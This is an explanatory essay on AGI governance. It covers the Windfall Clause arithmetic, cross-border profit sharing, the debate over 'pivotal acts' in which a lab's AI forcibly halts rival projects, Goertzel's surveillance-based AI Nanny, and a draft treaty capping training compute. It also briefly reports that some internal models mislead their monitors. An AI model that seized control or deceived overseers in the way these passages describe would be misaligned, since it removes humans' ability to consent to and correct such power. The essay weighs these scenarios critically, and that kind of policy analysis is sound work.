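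Renting computing time is cheaper, but the cost still adds up. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks, which uses up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At the same rate, an office worker who used a tenth as many tokens each working day would spend about $1,150 a year. That is a small expense for an American employer, but more than most people in the poorest countries earn in a year.

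A criminal can easily afford the same $46. A hacker needs only enough compute for one successful attack, while a country needs enough for millions of workers, patients and students. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model can therefore spread the ability to do harm much more evenly than the economic benefits. Supporters of open weights can answer that prices are falling quickly and that a poor country is still better off with an expensive model than with none. That is a good argument for publishing the weights of models that aren't especially dangerous.

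Governments can restrict computing power even when anyone can download a model's weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been able to use such chips abroad without importing them. If the rule slows those labs, their open models will fall further behind, and defenders will have more time to fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools.

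It could also make other countries doubt any American promise of guaranteed compute. A data centre operator in Malaysia might sign a contract with a local university today and find next year that the US government has changed the conditions for using the centre's chips.

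## How could AI profits be shared between countries?

A country that can't count on access to the strongest models could still receive part of the money those models earn. The AI boom is already helping some countries much more than others. In the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecast, 32 economies account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The countries with the best prospects help make AI hardware and are less exposed to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. Many poor countries import energy and have little connection to the AI industry.

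AGI could widen this gap. If it replaced office workers in Kenya, the Kenyan government would collect less income tax, while most of the profits would go to shareholders and tax authorities in other countries.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous. As with an income tax, a company would give nothing from its first slice of profit, then a rising percentage of each further slice. The thresholds are fractions of world output, so they rise as the economy grows.

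Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's latest estimate of world output. The table applies the percentages that O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally proposed.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars, for 2026 | Given away from this slice | Total owed at the top of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Up to $128 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
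| 0.1 to 1 percent | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1 percent | $11.5 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20 percent | $2.3 trillion |
| Above 10 percent | Above $12.8 trillion | 50 percent | No fixed top |

A lab that earned exactly 1 percent of world output would owe, in billions of dollars,

$$0.01 \times (1{,}280 - 128) \approx 11.5$$

At 10 percent of world output, it would owe

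$$11.5 + 0.20 \times (12{,}800 - 1{,}280) \approx 2{,}316$$

The lab would give away 0.9 percent of its profits in the first case and 18 percent in the second. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that would be $1.44 or $289 per person each year.

Anthropic would owe nothing today. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Even four quarters of profit like the second would total only 3 percent of the first threshold. The first threshold would also rise to $158 billion in 2031, when the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $158 trillion.

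Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a harder case because a contract would have to specify which profits count. Its operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, it would earn $162 billion a year and owe about $340 million. But its net income was only $26.5 billion, or $106 billion a year, which is below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues also had in mind profits that a company could earn only through a transformative breakthrough in AI, and much of Alphabet's income comes from search advertising.

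### Why signing costs little

A company that signs the Clause probably never pays anything, and if it does, the payments may be decades away. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of owing $A$ dollars a year, forever, starting in $t$ years. If $r$ is the rate at which it discounts future money, the expected cost today is

$$p \times \frac{A}{r} \times \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}$$

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Using a discount rate of about 10 percent, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. At exactly 10 percent, the formula gives closer to $1 billion. Either figure is modest for a permanent commitment. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million in 2010 dollars in that year alone.

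The promise would cost a leading lab much more now, so the best time to ask for it was earlier, when hardly anyone expected to have to keep it. If a lab had a 1 percent chance of earning 10 percent of world output every year from 2036, the Clause would cost it about $89 billion today. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic, so a lab of that size would give up nearly 5 percent of its value.

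This also matters legally, because American courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors knew at the time. Directors must act in their company's interest, but courts give them wide freedom to decide what that is, and have allowed large donations on the grounds that generosity can benefit a company. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them.

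A lab that signed in 2026 would find it harder to argue that the promise cost almost nothing. It could instead ask its shareholders to approve the gift, as Anthropic planned to do for its Public Benefit Fund.

### How a lab could avoid paying

A lab in a race may never show the profits that would trigger the Clause, because it spends what it earns on compute. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Whether a lab shows a profit also depends on the accounting rules used. Tully explains that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic made a loss of $80 billion under standard rules but an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, mainly because the standard figure included changes in the value of its convertible notes.

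The lab could also license its models cheaply to a company that hasn't signed, which would then earn the profits. A contract can prevent the simplest version of this by counting the profits of every subsidiary and affiliate. It would be harder to catch a license to a company that is independent on paper.

Even honest competition would greatly reduce the payments. If ten companies each earned 1 percent of world output, together they would owe $115 billion, while a single company with the same total profit would owe $2.3 trillion. The Clause is therefore much better suited to a world with one dominant lab than to the market of 2026.

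**Renegotiation.** A contract needs someone who can sue if the lab doesn't pay. A foundation could do this, but it could later agree to weaker terms with the lab, especially if the lab had chosen its trustees. OpenAI once had something similar to a Windfall Clause. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit. It abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before the cap had ever applied, and gave the nonprofit ordinary equity instead, which may turn out well for the nonprofit. Requiring several governments to consent to changes would make a contract harder to renegotiate, but it would also take longer to sign.

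No lab appears to have adopted the Clause itself. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the Clause "has mostly sat on the shelf" and suggests starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on electricity used by large AI data centres. At $3, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $26 million. That is very little, but a lab couldn't avoid the fee by reporting a loss.

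**Who spends the money?** O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes, but also acceptable enough to AI developers that they will sign. These aims can conflict, because a lab may prefer a foundation it knows well, while people in Nigeria may not see why that foundation should decide whether to fund their hospitals or their schools.

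When Anthropic proposed its fund in October 2026, it had not decided who would receive the money or who would govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Paying people directly would avoid some of these choices, but it would be difficult in the countries that need the money most. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites a finding that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, so many governments have no working system for sending payments.

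### Which other plans cross borders?

| Plan | Who pays | Who receives | Does it cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A lab that has signed, after very large profits | Whoever the distributors choose | Yes |
| Ordinary company tax | Profitable companies | The taxing country | Only through foreign aid |
| Tax by customer location | Companies with customers there | The customers' country | Yes |
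| Digital dividend | Digital companies, through taxes | Residents, if a national government runs it | No |
| Capital accounts | Government, perhaps with shares from AI companies | Americans | No |
| National wealth fund | AI companies' shareholders | The country's citizens | No |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Undecided | Possibly |
| Equity for countries in good standing | Investors in a joint AGI project | Those countries' governments | Yes |

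Ordinary taxes would raise much more than the Clause at first. If a lab earned 1 percent of world output, the American tax rate of 21 percent would bring in $269 billion, more than 20 times what the Clause would, but the money would go to the US government. *Democratising AI* (2023) raises the concern that taxes may still be insufficient if a few labs monopolise the profits, and treats the Clause as a middle way. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but defend the Clause because it needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and can send money abroad. They would also let the contract excuse a lab if taxes and the Clause together became too heavy a burden.

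Governments could tax companies where their customers are. Anthropic describes a reform by the tax expert David Gamage that would do this. It would also treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as a single company, which would reduce the gain from moving profits to a tax haven. If countries used this method to divide taxable profits among themselves, a lab with $100 billion in profits and 3 percent of its sales in Indonesia would have $3 billion of taxable profit there. At a 20 percent rate, Indonesia would collect $600 million.

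This would be more reliable than the Clause because it wouldn't depend on the lab's generosity. But a country whose people can't afford AI would receive almost nothing. The United States would also probably resist, since Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American companies' digital services.

Anthropic's proposals mostly concern Americans. Children in the US now get federal investment accounts at birth. Anthropic's framework would extend these accounts to young adults and to workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to everyone of working age. The government could fund them partly with shares in AI companies, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic wants to start while unemployment is still around 5 percent, because the accounts need years to grow.

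Anthropic says a digital dividend, a payment that governments would fund by taxing the digital sector, may become necessary if unemployment passes its historical peaks. It lists the idea alongside a universal basic income and an AI wealth fund, but has not endorsed it. Amodei has been more definite about the source of the money. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he suggested taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's framework describes its principles as global, but it contains no mechanism for paying anyone outside the United States.

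Altman's 5 percent stake and Senator Sanders's much larger fund would also benefit only Americans. So would the stakes that US officials were exploring in June, according to Chen's *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (2026). The owner of a stake in a lab could easily share it with other countries, and a stake starts to pay at much lower profits than the Clause does. At profits of 1 percent of world output, a 5 percent stake would have a claim to $64 billion, compared with $11.5 billion under the Clause. The Clause would provide more only once a lab earned about $1.6 trillion a year. Shares are therefore better for countries that need help before AGI has transformed the world economy, as long as those countries can sell some of them or the lab pays dividends.

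### Does sharing money slow the race?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that paying other countries could reduce hostile competition for AI's benefits. They don't test this, but Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much sharing might affect the labs. With three labs, a lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the risk by at least about 8.3 percent. About 7.5 points of that come from the chance to take the prize from rivals. If all three labs gave away 18 percent of the prize, the required cut would fall to 6.9 percent at best. Getting it below 1 percent would mean giving away at least 97 percent. A common rule would lower it further without taking anybody's profits.

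Money would probably matter even less to a rival government. Suppose a lab earned 10 percent of world output and divided its payment equally among everyone in the world. China would receive about $400 billion a year, just under 2 percent of its economy. A government that fears American weapons designed by AGI would hardly give up its own project for that sum, particularly when Washington could block the payment. Sharing profits on this scale would mainly compensate countries that have already lost the race or never entered it.

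Compensation can still support an agreement. India would get a similar sum, roughly a tenth of its economy, and might promise not to train dangerous models in return. Forethought's plan for a joint project uses free shares this way. But a payment that rises with a lab's profits would also give governments a reason to oppose rules that slow the lab down. If a long pause in development reduced those profits, a health ministry that relied on the money would have to cut its budget.

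## Should anyone be authorised to stop all other AGI projects?

Sharing profits or access gives a determined lab or government little reason to abandon a dangerous project. Some researchers have therefore asked whether anyone should be able to force such a project to stop. In the most drastic version of this idea, the first lab to build a safe AGI would use it to shut down every other project, without asking anyone's permission.

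### What counts as a pivotal act?

Yudkowsky and others call this kind of step a pivotal act. He wrote much of the alignment material on Arbital, a reference site whose page *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for an action that settles the outcome of AI development or makes a good outcome far more likely.

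The definition is deliberately narrow because researchers could otherwise call almost any useful work pivotal. Arbital says curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, since somebody could still build a catastrophic AI the next day. Raising the chance of a safe superintelligence from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 percent would not.

Most of the argument over pivotal acts is about those that lastingly prevent others from building catastrophic AI, but a pivotal act doesn't have to stop anyone. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that each could do 27 years of alignment work in a day.

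Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) argues that the world needs someone to stop all other AGI projects, because making one project safe is not enough if any careless project can kill everyone. He expects about five other actors to have that ability within two years of the leader, and weaker ones to follow as chips and algorithms improve. If the leading labs all held back, he argues, that would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

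Suppose that $n$ later projects each have an independent probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five projects each carry a 10 percent risk, the combined risk is 41 percent. With twenty projects, it is 88 percent, even if the first lab made no mistakes. Someone who thinks each project carries only a 1 percent risk would get about 5 percent for five projects, and would have much less reason to consider anything so drastic.

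The formula leaves out how a safe AGI could protect people from an unsafe one. A commenter in the online debate suggested that such an AGI could develop vaccines, deter attacks and help governments reach agreements, while its owner's lead kept growing. This would work well if defending were about as easy as attacking, but badly against something like an engineered pandemic. A careful project might also lose its lead to a faster, more careless one.

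Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because any AI strong enough to stop other projects could also kill everyone if its builders had made a mistake. He doesn't think labs are on course to align an AI that powerful.

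### Critch's case against the intention

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) is about labs that plan to shut down their competitors by force, including nonviolent methods such as destroying their data or threatening them.

The trouble begins with hiring, because the lab needs people who are willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to cooperate with other organisations. As the lab grows, its employees no longer all know each other, and they start to suspect newcomers of disloyalty. If the lab eventually gets a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them, which will make them worse at checking whether it is safe.

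Employees also change jobs, so other labs would find out about the plan. Those labs would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would take more risks to reach AGI first. In Gan's model, the chance to take the prize from rivals accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of a lab's 8.3 percent hurdle for accepting a month of delay. If the fear of being shut down increased that part by a fifth, the hurdle would rise to about 9.8 percent.

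Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first lab must therefore stop the others itself. Before the lab has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to have an emergency capability to disable an out-of-control AI's hardware, but he doesn't want AGI labs to build or hold that capability.

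In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch recommends reaching the same outcome through many actors. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and different states might install them in their own territory. Critch expects this to be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people. He admits it would take a lot of coordination and that humanity may not manage it.

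Critch's predictions about life inside such a lab are plausible, but he has no evidence from a lab that tried it. His point about rivals is stronger, because it depends only on the ordinary assumption that people who expect an attack prepare for it.

### Four replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting governments to act together. Wentworth thinks a single group is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging only the act and ignoring the harm that intending it causes beforehand.

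Wentworth also disputed the idea that a frightening demonstration leads to regulation. By 2022, everyone knew what a pandemic looked like, and there were many ideas for regulating gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had still not banned it. AI would probably be harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and companies can make far more money from it.

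Yudkowsky made the same comparison and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before trying anything harder. He also asked who would control the immune system's devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than a pivotal act mainly because it was vaguer. This criticism is fair, because a shutdown device that several governments install is still a weapon if it works in a country that didn't agree to it.

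The blogger Scott Alexander took a middle position. He agreed that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act. But he thought that a well-meaning lab that found itself able to stop every other project should probably do so, because it would then know that AGI was very close, that its rivals were probably not far behind, and that regulation had failed. Good people would have no reason to race each other under this norm, since each would be happy for any of the others to succeed.

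But nearly every lab thinks of itself as well-meaning, and its rivals may disagree. Alexander worried about a lab that acts before it is sure of its own AI, but asked whether labs would be biased when they weighed that risk. As a group they could be, even if each judged honestly. Suppose the act would be a disaster and each of five labs has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent, because the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

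Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, said he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration. Since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. To limit that group's power, he wants it only to end the immediate danger and then leave the long-term future to a process that allows people's moral views to develop. He points out that the Romans would have done terrible harm by fixing their values for all time, and that we would do the same by fixing ours.

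Soares hopes that anyone able to solve alignment would also be sane enough to give up power afterwards. But skill at mathematics or engineering is poor evidence of political restraint, and nobody outside the group that solved alignment could force it to do so. Forethought's joint project has a similar weakness, though in that case eight other governments could object.

### Has anyone banned gain-of-function research since?

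The United States has partly banned "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, prohibits federal funding for it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. It came roughly fifteen years after the public controversy over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. An earlier pause in some federal funding lasted from 2014 to 2017.

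According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though those that don't could hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The policy calls for an end to the research worldwide but cannot impose one. The government planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In the same report, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

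Wentworth's example is weaker than it was in 2022, because a government has now restricted its own scientists despite their objections. But the example still supports his doubts about worldwide action. It is also a poor model for AI, because the government could stop much of the pathogen research by refusing to fund it. Frontier labs get their money from investors and customers, so a funding ban would hardly affect them. And if AGI is only a few years away, fifteen years is far too long to wait.

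### Could one group make it last?

Even after a successful pivotal act, the lab responsible would have powerful enemies. If it destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat it as an attacker, seize its buildings and start rebuilding the chip factories. Defenders of the idea accept that the act wouldn't be pivotal unless it also prevented the rebuilding. To prevent that, the lab would have to resist every major army or persuade every major government to go along with it, and either would make it something close to a world government.

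An AI that could do this safely would need to understand politics, war and what people will tolerate, in situations its builders could not test beforehand. It might be as hard to align as any other superintelligence. That would remove much of the plan's appeal, which was that a lab could use a limited AI for one limited task and leave the harder problems until later. If some internal models already mislead the people who monitor them, as recent reports suggest, a lab has little reason to trust their successors with this task.

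The plan also leaves very little room for failure. If a lab had a 95 percent chance of stopping each of twenty rival projects, its chance of stopping them all would be only 36 percent. One engineer in the debate objected that intelligence doesn't remove the need to build things. In his experience, finding a solution took less than 1 percent of the effort, and the rest went on making it work. Even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. AI has become much faster at design since he wrote, but a lab that orders unusual equipment for months will still attract attention. Its own government could step in before the lab was ready.

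Gentler acts have problems too. Copying researchers into computers would not threaten anyone's property, but an AI able to do it might arrive only after other AI had become dangerous. An AI that peacefully persuaded every government to stop would have so much influence over them that it might differ little from one that had taken power.

A pivotal act may still be possible, but these objections show that it requires an unusual combination of conditions: a lab that has solved alignment for a very powerful AI, rivals that are close but not yet dangerous, and governments that can't intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves have since campaigned for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

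### If governments gave permission

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny", an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people. It would watch over the world and prevent dangerous technologies until humanity understood superintelligence better. It would be connected to surveillance systems everywhere and control large numbers of robots. Goertzel presented it as an idea worth considering, not as a finished plan.

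The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, from quickly making itself more intelligent, and from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Governments could openly authorise the Nanny, and it would need their help to access that surveillance. Their consent would make it less of a coup but hardly any easier to build safely. Its limits would be part of its programming, so they would work only if its builders had solved alignment. It would also have to judge for itself what most people would oppose.

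Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" argument gives a reason why governments might want the power to stop other projects, even without an AI to run it. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one day we may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make at home. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be 8,000 people worldwide.

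Today's world could not cope with that, because the police can't reliably prevent a crime that only one person knows about, and no authority can reliably make all states cooperate. Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball might take effective global governance and extremely effective policing, which could mean constant surveillance of everyone. He also warns that the same powers could make a tyranny permanent.

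AGI might become this kind of technology as it gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $10,000 in ten years. Inspecting a few large data centres would then no longer be enough. But this matters only if a dangerous model stays dangerous after everyone else has better ones, which is far from certain. The falling cost is therefore a good reason to prepare a power to stop AGI projects, but not to start monitoring everyone now.

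### What permission adds

A commenter complained that "legitimate" was a vague word people use to dismiss whatever they dislike. Critch agreed and replaced it with a reference to "a broader base of consensual actors". Legitimacy is easier to judge when broken down into consent, limits and a right of appeal.

| Who stops the projects | Who has agreed | What limits the power | Can a stopped project appeal? |
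|---|---|---|---|
| A lab acting alone | Nobody outside the lab | The lab's own intentions | No |
| An AI Nanny | The governments that authorise it | Goals built into the AI | Only if the AI allows it |
| Several states under published rules | The states that sign | Law, and officials who can refuse orders | Yes, if the states set up a court or panel |

Published limits could solve much of the problem that Critch described. A lab planning a pivotal act threatens all its rivals, however careful they are. If a state stops only projects that break a known rule, the others can protect themselves by obeying it. That should cause much less fear, though a project that expects to break the rule would still have a reason to hide and hurry.

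The U.S. Government's pathogen policy is a small-scale example of such limits. It lists the outcomes that make research dangerous. An independent body reviews doubtful projects, normally within 90 days, and reports publicly each year. Researchers who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Urgent projects can get a faster review if they are critical to national security. An AGI version of this exception would need especially careful wording, because every government could describe its own project as urgent and critical to national security.

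An appeal is useful only if the decision can be undone. A court can let a data centre switch its machines back on, but it can't restore destroyed chips. An authority with the power to stop AGI projects should therefore start with reversible measures, such as cutting off electricity, and destroy hardware only when nothing else would work in time.

### What permission leaves unsolved

Mistakes would be common even with good inspectors. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 large training runs are dangerous, and a test classifies both safe and dangerous runs correctly 99 percent of the time. It would catch nearly all of the 10 but also raise about 100 false alarms, so about ten out of every eleven runs it flagged would be harmless. Human review would help, but there might be little time for it if an AI is moving fast.

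If 190 states signed a treaty and three refused, shutting down a project in one of those three without its consent would still be an act of force and could start a war. Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse is as hard to answer for a treaty as for Critch's immune system. A broad agreement can reduce the number of refusals and make other states more willing to help, but it can't make a nuclear-armed state obey.

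Another defender of pivotal acts compared them to firefighting, since nobody holds a vote while a building burns. But firefighters may break down doors because the public gave them that power before the fire, and they answer for it afterwards, so the comparison better supports requiring permission in advance. Firefighters also have no stake in which buildings survive, whereas a lab that shut down its competitors would gain a monopoly on AGI. So would an international project that built AGI while deciding who else could. Whoever gets the power to stop AGI projects should therefore not be allowed to run one.

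## How would an international enforcement body work?

An enforcement body needs rules that inspectors can check and someone to act when a project breaks them. One of the most detailed plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have.

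The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty would limit the training, chips and research used to build AI. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so accusers wouldn't have to prove intent.

### Who would run it?

Article III creates an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. The technical body would keep a register of chips, approve training methods and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

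Two governments can decide faster than 190, but they would also make the rules for everyone else. Under Article XIV, the Council alone could amend the treaty, and other members could only make recommendations. France, for example, would have to accept inspections and give up any AGI project under rules that the United States and China could later rewrite.

### What could people still train?

Article IV would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect would be limited to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as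 medical technology or self-driving cars.

Article V requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would be affected. Each can do about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second under good conditions. The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore reach the lower threshold in

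$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15}} = 625{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about a week. The ban starts at 100 times as many operations, which would take the same chips about two years. People could easily exceed the lower threshold in secret, but breaking the ban would take a lot of patience or many more chips.

If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ operations costs only about $5,600. A university department could therefore need the signatures of two foreign officials for a small, inexpensive project.

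The ban would also rule out training anything like today's frontier models. By 2025, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B had already used four to five times the limit, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it. Labs rarely publish the training compute of their newest models, so outsiders have to estimate it from costs. The bridge-power blueprint projected that the largest training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion. At $2 an hour per H100, that would pay for about $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations, 2,000 times the limit. If the run cost the $5 billion to $10 billion that Dario Amodei expected, it would use closer to $10^{28}$.

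### What do better algorithms do to the limits?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. If a model takes $C_0$ operations to train today, an equally capable one will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

operations after $t$ years. A model that needs $10^{24}$ now would need only $10^{22}$ after a little over four years, and someone could then train it in a week on 16 unregistered chips. A model as good as the estimated 2026 frontier would fit under the ban after about seven years.

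Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the limits unsafe before anyone had time to lower them.

The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips and eventually monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. The treaty therefore also restricts research.

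### How would inspectors find the chips?

Large data centres that a government has registered are the easiest to check. Under Article VII, inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

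New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies are involved in making them. ASML has a monopoly on the machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the special memory they need. Article VI would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but linked only 15 percent to a particular building. They expect investigators to trace many of the rest, but that would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

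Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The times in the table assume that each chip does about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. The last threshold is the estimate for the largest run of 2026.

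| H100s or equivalent | Time to $10^{22}$ | Time to $10^{24}$ | Time to $2 \times 10^{27}$ | Chance of finding them if nobody hides them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 4,000 years | Very low |
| 100 | 1 day | 4 months | 640 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 64 years | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1 day | 6 years | High |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 8 months | Very high |

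For now, the sites that are hardest to find are far too small to train a frontier model. But a government could disguise a bigger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that the 10,000-chip figure for satellites comes from a single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could complete a 2026-sized training run in eight months if someone managed to gather them in one place and keep them secret.

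The draft is also inconsistent about how long the search would take. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100s, but the estimate in an appendix is two years for the smallest groups. The appendix is more realistic, and its schedule starts with the most dangerous sites. It covers those with over 10,000 chips on the first day, over 1,000 by the tenth day and over 100 by the hundredth.

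### Could anyone police research?

Article VIII bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Researchers could still develop AI for a specific purpose, such as finding new drugs. Under Article IX, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI developers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

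The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But these researchers' experiments can use very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the treaty's drafters, reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A team could do that work without reaching the 16-chip limit.

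A discovery made on eight chips is less useful if nobody can apply it on 8,000. Researchers also need big data centres to test ideas properly, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors at those data centres could reject any training code that used an unfamiliar method. The ban would also deter investors and most law-abiding scientists. Scher guesses that research on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If it fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold drop in required compute would take about 42 years instead of four.

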